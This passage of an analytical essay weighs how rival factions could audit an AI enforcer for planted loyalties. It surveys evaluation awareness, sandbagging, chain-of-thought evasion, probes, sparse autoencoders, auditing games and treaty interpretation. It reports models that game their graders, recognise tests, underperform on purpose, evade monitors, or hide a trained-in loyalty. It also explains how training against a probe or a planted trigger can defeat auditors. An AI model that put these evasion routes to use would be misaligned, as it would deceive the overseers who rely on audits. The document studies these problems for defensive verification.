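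Lamerton and Roger also tried swapping names, repeating the full-knowledge audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the favoured one. The five fixed techniques revealed a loyalty in 18 per cent of answers for the real favourite and 4 to 8 per cent for the others. With 50 answers per name, that is 9 answers against 2 to 4, which is suggestive but not conclusive. When the auditor knew the name but not the condition, a similar comparison with Petri showed no clear difference.

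Screening the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger made three more versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, with loyal examples making up 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 per cent of the training data. All three still became loyal, and an auditor who knew the name detected the loyalty in at most 0.7 per cent of answers. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each training set on a five-point scale of concern. Of the conversations given the highest rating, 5 of 7 were loyal examples in the first set, 3 of 5 in the second and 1 of 3 in the third. One suspicious conversation is enough to start an investigation. But the three samples should have contained about 12, 6 and 3 loyal examples, so the highest rating probably caught at most half of them.

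The screening was also looking for something easy to spot, since an assistant that encourages political violence would alarm any reader. The equivalent for the enforcer would be a polite ruling that one of A's invoices counts as famine relief. A screening model that didn't know what to look for would probably give that ruling the lowest rating.

### What a rival already knows

Most auditors don't know whom a model might secretly serve, but C suspects only A, B, or the two together. C therefore starts at the fourth level, where the fixed techniques began to work. If 5 per cent of answers reveal the loyalty, C needs about 60 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one that does.

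C can also guess when a loyalty would be useful. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary under each possible condition and comparing the results. They estimate that each combination needs about 20 conversations, which would make a broad search infeasible for an ordinary auditor. But C could manage the 12,000 conversations needed to test three suspects under 200 conditions, such as a large payment at the end of a quarter or a dispute over a port.

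This still may not be enough, for several reasons:

- C has to think of the right condition. A could choose one that has nothing to do with the pact, like the payment reference.
- A knows that C suspects it and can train the model to withstand C's likely questions. Lamerton and Roger's models had no training against these particular audits, and they expect a well-funded attacker to do better.
- C can't easily tell a real confession from an invented one. If the enforcer admits under pressure to serving A, it might make the same admission about C.
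- The loyalty might not include anything to confess. A model that has merely learned to read A's invoices generously may have no description of that habit to give.

Statistical evidence is also easy for a rival to dispute. If C reports that the enforcer favoured A in 18 per cent of tests and others in 6 per cent, A can say that C chose the prompts to produce this result. Sealed name-swapped cases would partly answer that objection, because C wrote them before it saw the model. C can refuse to sign without convincing A, but it may need to convince B, or whoever decides which faction is to blame if the pact collapses.

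### Models that recognise a test

The statistics so far rest on the assumption that the enforcer treats a test like a real case. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, would break that assumption. Suppose a rigged model cheats only when it believes a case is real, and it recognises 90 per cent of C's tests. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean cases are evidence of how it treats real ones.

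| Share of 10,000 tests the model recognises | 95% bound on its failure rate in cases it believes are real |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 50% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 3% |
| All | No bound |

C doesn't know which row applies, and the published measurements suggest it shouldn't assume the first. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's) the newest model had the highest score. The four models with public weights scored 0.78 to 0.81, so choosing an open model wouldn't solve the problem.

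These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they then act differently. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly, and they took their real conversations from public collections, which may not match any company's traffic. Writing style complicated the measurement as well. All the models rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use, and which model had written a transcript explained about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

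Some of the evidence comes from models that mentioned being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of one group of test runs. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such remarks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. Anthropic reports a significantly higher rate for the later Sonnet 5 than for its earlier models.

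A model may also suspect a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the same third-party notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic looked at the model's internal activity and found signs of suspecting a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. Counted by turns, 6.5 per cent showed these signs only internally, and 0.3 per cent showed them both internally and in the text. Someone who read only the text would have missed more than nine-tenths of the turns with clear internal signs. Anthropic says the later Mythos 5 also has significant awareness of tests, which the model does not always put into words.

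Measurements can also conflict. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi notes that the model more often mentioned being tested than Mythos Preview did, that data from Petri showed the opposite, and that Anthropic thinks the Petri result is wrong. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem.

OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how hard it is to interpret a clean test result. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. A critic's post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, discusses a honeypot test in which the testers left a tempting shortcut in the surrounding software. Astra never took it, but in at least half of the runs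 its written reasoning considered how the testers would grade it.

Astra may simply be better behaved, and thinking about grades doesn't prove that it would otherwise have taken the shortcut. But because it thought about grades, the test can't distinguish a model that respects limits from one that does so only when it expects a grade. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

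A model can also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to underperform without being caught, it could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning. The testers had instructed it to do this, so the result doesn't show that Astra is inclined to sandbag on its own. But in the reserve, A may have given the enforcer the same instruction during training.

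A model that recognises a test may still misjudge what the testers want. In an example from OpenAI, a model correctly identifies an alignment evaluation but wrongly concludes that it will earn the reward by obeying dangerous instructions. Failing the test for that reason would be as misleading as passing it by guessing what the testers wanted. OpenAI also found that models' reasoning about grading could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was being evaluated.

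### Testers as capable as the enforcer

In their Forethought essay on lock-in, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that testers can stop a system from saving its bad behaviour for real life if they are at least as capable as the system. The system can recognise a test only by noticing some flaw in it, and equally capable testers could notice the same flaw and remove it, leaving the system unsure whether it is being tested. They would also recognise a harmful action, because if the system can see that an action would damage the institution, so can they.

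The first condition is that the testers are as capable as the enforcer. The essay suggests that an institution could guarantee this by never improving its AI, or could upgrade in small steps, using many testers and more computing power to check each slightly stronger system. The factions have an easier option, because an enforcer that reads invoices doesn't need to be the strongest model available. C could insist on a modest one and rent a stronger model to design its tests, though a weaker enforcer may judge difficult cases worse.

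C also has to be able to build the test. It might realise that its invented ledger looks false because the ledger lacks ten years of plausible trade, and still be unable to invent that trade. The factors of RSA-2048 are an extreme case, since the testers know exactly what is missing but cannot produce it.

The testers must also be trying to find faults. The essay describes a hypothetical single institution whose AI systems test copies of themselves. If A has rigged the enforcer, copies used as testers may also be loyal to A and approve everything. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises a milder concern, that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family and may agree because they share assumptions. C needs a tester with a different origin, but may be the faction least able to build one.

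The argument also does not cover planted triggers, because it concerns what a system can deduce, and a trigger is a secret that A and the model already share. A tester cannot deduce a reference number that A drew at random, however intelligent the tester is.

Current tests fall well short of the standard the essay describes. In the study by Li and colleagues, the three strongest models identified transcripts from a group of well-known benchmarks as tests in more than 83 per cent of their answers, on average. This doesn't refute the argument, because most benchmark designers were trying to measure skill and had no reason to disguise their questions, but it suggests that believable tests have to be designed deliberately.

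The reserve has an advantage over a company testing a general assistant, because the enforcer reads only one kind of material, all of it text. Its input doesn't directly show whether it is running in C's office or B's data centre. C can take last quarter's real records, change one amount, correct the totals to match, and run the case in its own office. A date before the enforcer started work would reveal the test, and so would a missing bank signature if the model could check signatures. C can't forge the bank's signature, so a separate program should verify the signatures and remove them before the model reads the file.

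C should give the most weight to cases where cheating would bring the largest gain, such as a request from A to withdraw almost the whole reserve. The essay likewise recommends testing high-stakes situations far more than routine ones. But real examples of these are rare or don't exist, so C has to invent more of the record, and an invented record is easier to recognise. The essay also suggests examining the system's internal computations to see whether it is trying to work out if it is in a test.

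## Looking for hidden aims inside the model

If C has the weights, it can record every number the model computes while reaching a verdict and search those numbers for signs that the model favours A. Interpretability is the set of methods for inferring what a model represents or aims at from its internal computations. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns. So even A may not know everything its model has learned, but C mostly worries about what A put there on purpose.

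### Evidence of absence

C needs an inspection that shows the enforcer has no hidden aim, and the result has to hold even though A expected the inspection and had months to prepare. Each faction must also be able to repeat the inspection with its own tools, or C will again have to trust someone else's result.

Current methods are better at finding hidden aims than at ruling them out. If an inspector finds a suspicious pattern that appears only when the enforcer reads A's invoices, C has good grounds for refusing to sign. If the inspector finds nothing, the enforcer may still have a hidden aim that the inspection missed. How strongly a clean result counts against a hidden aim depends on how often the inspection would catch one that somebody had planted.

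Suppose C thinks it equally likely that A did or didn't plant a loyalty, and that the inspection never raises a false alarm. A clean result then leaves C with these doubts:

| Share of planted aims that the inspection catches | Chance that A planted one, after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 22% | 44% |
| 58% | 30% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 99% | 1% |

The two lower rates come from a 2026 benchmark described below. To be 95 per cent sure that the model follows the rules, C needs a method that catches about 95 per cent of planted aims, including those A designed to evade it. If C had initially seen only a 10 per cent chance of a planted aim, which is seldom the case between rivals, a catch rate of 58 per cent would be enough.

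### Probes

For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that turns activations into a score, such as the probability that the model is stating something it believes is false. Researchers build a probe by collecting activations from labelled examples and fitting the classifier to them.

Real lists have thousands of numbers, but suppose each had only two, and a typical honest answer gave (1, 2) and a typical lie gave (3, 1). A probe that doubles the first number and subtracts the second scores the honest answer 0 and the lie 5, so it could flag any answer that scores above 2.5.

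A probe trained to detect lying learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be lying. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained only on plainly written examples fail after trivial changes of style. Adding examples in four other styles made the probes work on styles that were not in the training data. One kind of probe in the same study reacted to instructions to deceive, whether or not the model then deceived anyone.

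In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues caught backdoored models with very simple probes. Lamerton and Roger consider it an open question whether such probes would work on models trained to resist detection. Probes have improved considerably since 2024. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on about 153,000 transcripts, some of which contained a statement that contradicted a fact given earlier. They tested the probes on eight versions of a 27-billion-weight model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. An interrogator asked each version about its real goal and about goals it didn't have, so only some of its denials were lies.

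On five of the eight versions, a false denial scored higher than a true one between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent of the time. The figure was 81 and 83 per cent on two others, and 63 per cent on a version trained to underperform at maths. The team gives evidence that this last version may not have believed it had the goal when questioned. A much simpler check, which asked each model whether it had just answered truthfully and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie, did about as well. Its median was 91.3 per cent, against 90.8 for a new and more elaborate type of probe that the team designed.

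The eighth version is the closest to what C fears. Its trainers made it steer enterprise customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and behave normally with free users. When a system message described the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94 per cent of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the true ones. When the message described a free user, the probe caught 2 per cent of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character with free users, one that in some sense has no hidden goal. If the enforcer is loyal to A only when it handles invoices from one port, C could question it about everything else and find only honest denials.

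These probes also look only for statements the model treats as false. An enforcer that has learned to read A's invoices generously may treat its verdicts as correct, so there would be no lie to detect.

A can also get around a probe by training the model against it. In the two-number example, A could teach the model to produce (3, 6), which scores 0, when it lies. Cundy and Gleave reported in 2025 that training a model against a lie detector can make the model more honest or teach it to evade the detector.

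### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of patterns, called features, from the model's activations on a large body of ordinary text. Any given activation is approximately the sum of a few of these features.

For example, the activation (5, 3) might be three times the feature (1, 1) plus twice the feature (1, 0). An inspector looks up the texts in which (1, 1) was strongest and, if they are all about harbours, labels the feature "harbours". The result is a short list of labelled features for each token. C would look for a feature such as "excuse this" that becomes active on A's invoices but not on C's.

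The autoencoder's dictionary of features may have no entry for a rare idea, such as a planted loyalty. The features' labels are guesses based on examples. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a known failure of the method, because retraining the autoencoder from different random numbers gives different features. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that two dictionaries for the same 8-billion-weight model shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

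This is awkward for factions that each want to use their own tools. If C's dictionary has a feature for favouring A and A's doesn't, A will say the feature is an accident of training. The factions could instead train one dictionary together, using a random seed drawn by commit-and-reveal after A has published the hash of the finished model. Everyone would then get the same dictionary, and A couldn't have adapted the model to that specific dictionary, though it could still have adapted it using many similar ones.

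### Explanations in plain words

A newer method describes a model's activations in sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two copies of the model under study. One copy writes a short description of a single activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The finished systems recover 60 to 80 per cent of the variation between activations.

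That objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, but they turned out to be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian, which led the team at Anthropic to discover faulty training data.

The descriptions also contain false details. The team found that these usually fit the general theme, and that a claim repeated across neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used 40 conversations to test how well reconstruction distinguishes true claims from false ones. A true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat fluent versions of itself with one, two or four false claims only 56 to 64 per cent of the time,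 where guessing would give 50.

So the training rewards descriptions that distinguish the right activation from many others, and one false sentence does little to prevent that. For C, "checking the invoice against clause 4" and "looking for a reason to excuse the invoice" might be nearly interchangeable. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims and improved results on several auditing tests, but found that long training can make some of those results worse.

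### Comparing the enforcer with its parent

If the enforcer is a fine-tuned version of an older model, C can feed the same texts to both and compare their activations. One tool for this is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' activations joined end to end. A feature that matters for only one of the models may reflect a change made by fine-tuning.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) suggests that crosscoders may be poorly suited to finding backdoors, because the signal is the change between the models, which a crosscoder captures only indirectly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes its version as a first step that needs checking by other means, not as a way to find every difference.

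Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning works best when the fine-tuning is narrow. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which an AI agent that could make this comparison identified the subject of the training much better than agents that could only question the model. But the factions already know the subject of the enforcer's training. Honest fine-tuning on the pact's cases will also change how the model handles A's invoices, and C would have to distinguish that change from a planted one.

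The comparison also won't reveal the loyalty if A made the parent and the loyalty was already in it, since both models would have it. Jointly training a base model and fine-tuning it each quarter would help C here too, because C could compare every new enforcer with a parent whose training it had checked.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer. For the enforcer, this text would already be in the decision log, and C could read it or have another model flag suspicious passages. C would not need access to the model's weights, but the method fails if the written reasoning leaves out what determined the verdict.

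OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. As with Astra's sandbagging, the evidence comes largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI has seen no sign of messages concealed in innocent-looking text, so it thinks evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. This is less reassuring for the reserve, because deciding whether one invoice is famine relief may be such a task. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

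Astra's design caused a separate worry because it uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. The factions could refuse to use a model of this type.

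A could also deliberately make the chain of thought unreliable by rewarding the enforcer for notes that sound fair whatever the verdict. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention several incidents in which developers accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought during training.

In that case C would want to see the reasoning that the model doesn't write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a tool for reading some of it, called the Jacobian lens. The tool calculates how a tiny change in an activation would shift the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text, and averages this over a thousand prompts. For any activation, it gives a ranked list of the words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

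The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please a flawed automatic grader, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code. It showed "fake" and "fictional" during some safety tests, and when the team removed those representations, the model displayed malicious tendencies that it had not otherwise shown.

The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. More fundamentally, it can read only a small part of what the model represents. When that part was suppressed, the models could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though they struggled with more complex reasoning. Leniency towards A's paperwork could be one of those automatic inferences, in which case the lens might never show a word for it.

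### How often auditors succeed

Blind auditing games test all of this at once. One group plants a hidden aim in a model, and another has to find it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known game, Marks and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 as the target in 2025. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, according to which the automatic graders used in AI training share 52 odd preferences, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences while hiding that it was doing so. The auditors had to discover that the model behaved oddly in order to please the graders. Three of the four teams succeeded.

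They had access to the model's training data, which A would be unlikely to give C. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes with this model depended crucially on that access. When they repeated the audit in 2026 with AI agents in place of people, agents that had the right part of the data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Without any training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that could read descriptions of the activations found the motive 12 to 15 per cent of the time, while agents without the descriptions found it less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders turned up a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive.

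*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at Britain's AI Security Institute with a more hostile opponent, a red team that made five models, two of which underperformed on purpose unless the input contained a password. The team gave some models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours of work with transcripts, prompts and probes, the auditors flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two that underperformed on purpose. They then had 80 more hours in which they could also train the models, but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than guessing would have averaged.

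*AuditBench*, a larger study published in February 2026, used 56 versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

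| Exercise | Auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden motive, 2025 | Four human teams | 3 of 4 teams |
| Sandbagging game, 2025 | One human team | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
| AuditBench, conversation only | AI agent | 35.5% of runs |
| AuditBench, best tool | AI agent | 58.0% of runs |
| AuditBench, hardest models, average over all tools | AI agent | 22.2% of runs |
| Hidden motive, 2026, no training data | AI agent with activation descriptions | 12–15% of runs |
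| Hidden motive, 2026, no training data | AI agent without them | Under 3% of runs |

The best tool in *AuditBench* had another model write many opening passages for the target model to continue, outside the usual chat format, and did not look inside the target. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the auditing agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on those trained hardest not to confess. One tool added a pattern to the models' activations to try to make them more honest, but they then confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent.

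Internal tools did sometimes help. In one group, the agent found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. But the agent did not always draw the right conclusion from the evidence a tool produced. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced features about the format of programming problems, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

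A would train the model in the same way as the models that were hardest to audit, by showing it examples of the behaviour and then penalising it for mentioning them. *AuditBench* also overstates the value of its methods to C, because all 56 of its models had something to find, so it doesn't measure how often an auditor would accuse a clean one. The sandbagging game did measure this, and the auditors accused every clean model they were given.

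### Whether better tools could close the gap

Optimists can point out that these methods are young and improving quickly. Translating activations into words raised one audit's success rate from under 3 per cent to at least 12 per cent. The deception probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues were still improving with more training data when the data ran out. In a separate test, the probes monitored AI agents that had secretly been given a second task. On the largest Qwen model, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps that served the secret task than a strong language model reading the transcript did.

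AI inspectors also make it easy to repeat an inspection. If each run has a 22 per cent chance of identifying the hidden aim, and runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 runs identifies it is over 99 per cent. But runs of the same model aren't independent, and 20 of them would produce up to 200 guesses to check. Sheshadri and colleagues found that checking a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with one, which gives C an advantage because it already has the hypothesis that the enforcer favours A.

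The factions can also choose an enforcer trained so that people can follow what it computes. Barez and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including forcing most of the weights to zero so that each part of the network has few connections. OpenAI researchers who tried this in 2025 could trace how their models did simple tasks, but found it hard to keep the models understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. That is about a thousandth of the size of the 70-billion-weight enforcer, and nobody has shown that a model so small could judge whether a shipping bill counts as famine relief.

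Smaller models can be harder to inspect with some methods. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that every type of probe did far worse on the smallest model in each family. If the factions want to rely on probes, a mid-sized model may suit them better than the smallest one that can do the job.

Sceptics hold that no inspection can establish that a model has no hidden aims. Their strongest evidence against current methods is the Bird Labs model, where changing one line of the context cut the share of lies a probe caught from 94 per cent to 2 per cent. There are also mathematical proofs that no efficient test can find certain backdoors, so absence can't be proved in general, though these proofs don't cover ordinary language models. Sceptics can also argue that a model's maker could design backdoors to escape inspection. *AI Integrity* (2026) accepts that attackers could do this, though it recommends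 inspecting a model's internals because doing so often reveals backdoors that questioning misses. Barez and colleagues are unsure whether current methods are suited to the most serious failures.

Much of the dispute is about whether a hidden aim must leave a trace that somebody can read. Most of the optimists' successes involve models that had, in effect, learned a description of their own secret. The Haiku model, for example, was trained on an invented study about it. If A used only examples to train in the loyalty, there might be no such description, and *AuditBench* found that models trained on examples were harder to audit than models trained on documents.

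None of the audits in the table comes close to catching 95 per cent of planted aims when the auditors lack the training data, so the evidence so far favours the sceptics by C's standard. Better methods might still reach that rate for a modest model with one narrow job.

The factions could test how well their inspectors find hidden loyalties. Each would secretly plant loyalties in some copies of the enforcer, leave other copies alone, and hand them all to the others' inspectors. The results would give C a catch rate and a false-alarm rate for this model, to replace the guesses in the first table. They would still be weak evidence of whether C could catch a trick that A had saved for the real enforcer.

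### Who builds the inspection tools

Every method here except reading the chain of thought needs both the weights and tools that somebody has to build. If A supplies the tools, it can leave the incriminating feature out of a dictionary or fit a probe to miss the kind of lie A wants to hide. So C has to build its own tools, or at least rebuild A's from the published recipe and data.

A tool that C builds can still carry the influence of the enforcer's maker. The method that describes activations in words trains two copies of the model under inspection, so if A has rigged the enforcer, C's interpreter begins with the same rigging. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit this shared origin for part of their success, because it gave the interpreter the target's hidden knowledge. They think such an interpreter may report honestly even when the model wouldn't, because training rewards it for putting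 everything important into the description. But if a single false or missing claim barely affects the score, training would do little to remove a habit of leaving A out of the descriptions. Their interpreter also learned its style from summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, so C would have to consider that model's influence as well.

An inspector that shares the enforcer's bias will overlook it. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether probes, which read a model's activations, could detect such a bias anyway. They used Chinese models, which often repeat Beijing's position on sensitive questions. They assumed the auditor had only Chinese models to work with, none of which would flag such answers as false. The probes separated truthful from deceptive answers at least 98 per cent of the time on all but the smallest model. In the reserve, C might use a probe to catch a bias that no AI inspector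 built by A would report.

Renting an inspector from an outside company brings in another party with its own rules. In the monitoring tests, commercial models from Anthropic and OpenAI did worse than the best public ones because the providers blocked many requests. A provider could interrupt C's inspection just as it turned up something dangerous.

Whether C must verify an AI inspector as strictly as it verifies the enforcer depends on what the inspector reports. If the inspector claims that the enforcer excuses payments through one of A's ports, each faction can check the claim without trusting the inspector, using a version of the name-swapping test that changes only the port. A dishonest inspector could waste the factions' time with false leads, but it couldn't make a false lead pass that check.

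Nobody can check a report of no findings in the same way. If the inspector is loyal to A, incompetent, or unable to detect this kind of aim, its report looks the same as an honest one about a clean model. C would then need the same seven assurances about the inspector that it needs about the enforcer, and if it used a second inspector to get them, it would need them about that inspector too.

Letting each faction bring its own inspector is a partial answer. A planted aim then survives only if every inspector misses it, and faction A's inspector can't suppress what faction C's finds. The arrangement fails if C's inspector is too weak to find anything.

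The factions also have to decide when to show one another their tools. If C publishes its probes before A has finished the model, A can train against them. If C never publishes them, A and B can't reproduce its findings. C can instead seal its tools, as it does its test cases, and reveal them once A has published the model's hash. The tools stay secret for only one quarter, since A can use them when it trains the next enforcer. C can easily replace a probe, but it would soon run out of new ideas for what to look for.

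## Applying the agreed rules to disputed facts

Even if A planted nothing, B runs the agreed package, and the enforcer has no hidden aim, the enforcer can still reach verdicts the factions never agreed to. It may read a clause differently from the people who signed it, or apply the clause correctly to a false record.

### How a text becomes behaviour

The factions can give a language model the text of their pact with every case, and they can also train the model on it, but the model doesn't execute the pact line by line as a computer executes a program. Large developers already train models on such texts, including Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec.

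In a typical procedure, the model answers a set of practice cases, a grader (a person or another model) scores each answer against the text, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The text therefore affects the weights only through the scores on those cases. Suppose clause 4 allows "transport of food to a region with a declared shortage". If the practice cases are rice shipments on cargo ships, which the grader allows, and yachts, which it refuses, the model could learn the clause, or it could learn to allow all cargo ships. Both rules would earn full marks, so the difference would go unnoticed until a case came up such as a cargo ship carrying cement, which clause 4 doesn't cover.

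The factions therefore have to agree on the cases and the grader as well as the pact's text. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists points in a model's development at which several parties could decide jointly, including the choice of data, the treatment of conflicting labels and the training objective. Training that penalises a wrongful freeze nine times as heavily as a missed violation sets a standard of proof, even if the pact doesn't mention one.

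### Vague terms, gaps and conflicts

The closest legal proposal is *Treaty-Following AI*. It adapts the earlier idea of law-following AI, in which developers build agents that refuse to break the law. A treaty-following agent would work loyally for the state that deploys it but refuse any action that breaches a designated treaty. Before acting, it would look for clauses the action might breach, reason through the plausible readings of each, and consult further sources if the text didn't settle the meaning. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and act only if that risk was acceptable under the treaty.

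The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) provides the default rules for interpreting vague terms. An interpreter takes the ordinary meaning of the words, given their context and the treaty's purpose, and considers how the parties have applied the treaty since. If the meaning is still ambiguous, the interpreter may consult the negotiating records. In the ordinary meaning, a payment for diesel is not famine relief. But if the lorries that carry the rice need diesel, the clause's purpose supports counting the payment as relief, and so does past practice if all three factions accepted such a payment last year. The parties can also avoid the question by agreeing on a special definition of the term.

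When a treaty has a gap, the interpreter turns to other rules of international law that bind the parties. That could mean reading an enormous number of treaties and judgments for every decision, so under the proposal an agent could consult one body of law at a time and stop when it finds guidance. The search order could then decide the case, so the factions would have to fix it in advance.

Two clauses can also conflict. One might require the bank to pay within ten days while another forbids payment until a fourteen-day review ends. *Treaty-Following AI* recommends a human tribunal whose rulings the agents would follow. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases before any real dispute arises, which would give the factions practice cases with authoritative answers. However, its rulings might drift from what the parties meant, and a party that disliked this might leave.

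An enforcer needs more authority than a treaty-following agent, which interprets the treaty to govern its own conduct and whose readings don't bind anybody else. Under the proposal, each state is expected to want an agent that favours the defensible reading that suits that state, as its lawyers do now, and the hope is that states will overlook small differences. In the reserve, one enforcer has to choose one reading for everybody. The factions could tell it to freeze an account only if there is a breach under every reasonable reading, and to send other cases to the tribunal. This protects C from an eccentric interpretation, but it also lets A spend freely where reasonable readings differ while the tribunal deliberates.

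### How steadily models read the same rule

AI systems already write respectable legal arguments. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that AI-written briefs submitted anonymously to the 2025 Jessup competition, a leading moot court in international law, received average to superior scores. The judges praised their organisation and clarity but found the legal analysis weaker. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that models could describe the correct method for identifying a rule of customary law, but questioning them about how they had reached an answer showed that they had searched the general literature instead of applying that method.

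Consistency may matter more than eloquence in an enforcer. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme (2025) repeatedly asked three leading models the same 500 legal questions, drawn from real cases, with randomness switched off. Depending on the model, the answer changed at least once on roughly a tenth to a half of the questions. Those models date from 2024, and exact arithmetic would remove this kind of variation. But Jonathan Choi (2025) found that models' judgments about the meaning of legal terms were also highly sensitive to how he phrased the prompt. A machine with exact arithmetic would give the same answer to the same file every time, but could still change its answer if somebody rewrote one sentence of the file.

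A faction can practise on its own copy of the model to find wordings that change the verdict. If each wording has an independent one-in-twenty chance of getting a forbidden payment excused, faction A has a 64 per cent chance of finding one that works in twenty tries. The factions can reduce A's control over the wording by having another program rewrite each document after A files it, using a random seed that nobody knew beforehand. The enforcer then judges several rewritten versions, and if the verdict changes between them, the case goes to the tribunal. The factions would also have to test that the rewriting program preserves the facts.

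*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), by Jifan Zhang and colleagues, tested written specifications by giving 12 leading models more than 300,000 requests, each of which forced a choice between two values that a specification might endorse. The models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Frequent violations of OpenAI's specification by its own models were 5 to 13 times as common on the requests that divided the 12 models. Models that judged whether an answer complied with the specification agreed with one another only moderately.

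Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requests, so these figures don't describe ordinary use. But disputes over the reserve will also mostly involve difficult cases. The factions could use the method before signing by running several models on thousands of invented payments and rewriting the clauses on which the models disagree most. Agreement among the models wouldn't prove that a clause is clear, since they might all misread it in the same way.

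### Staying within its authority

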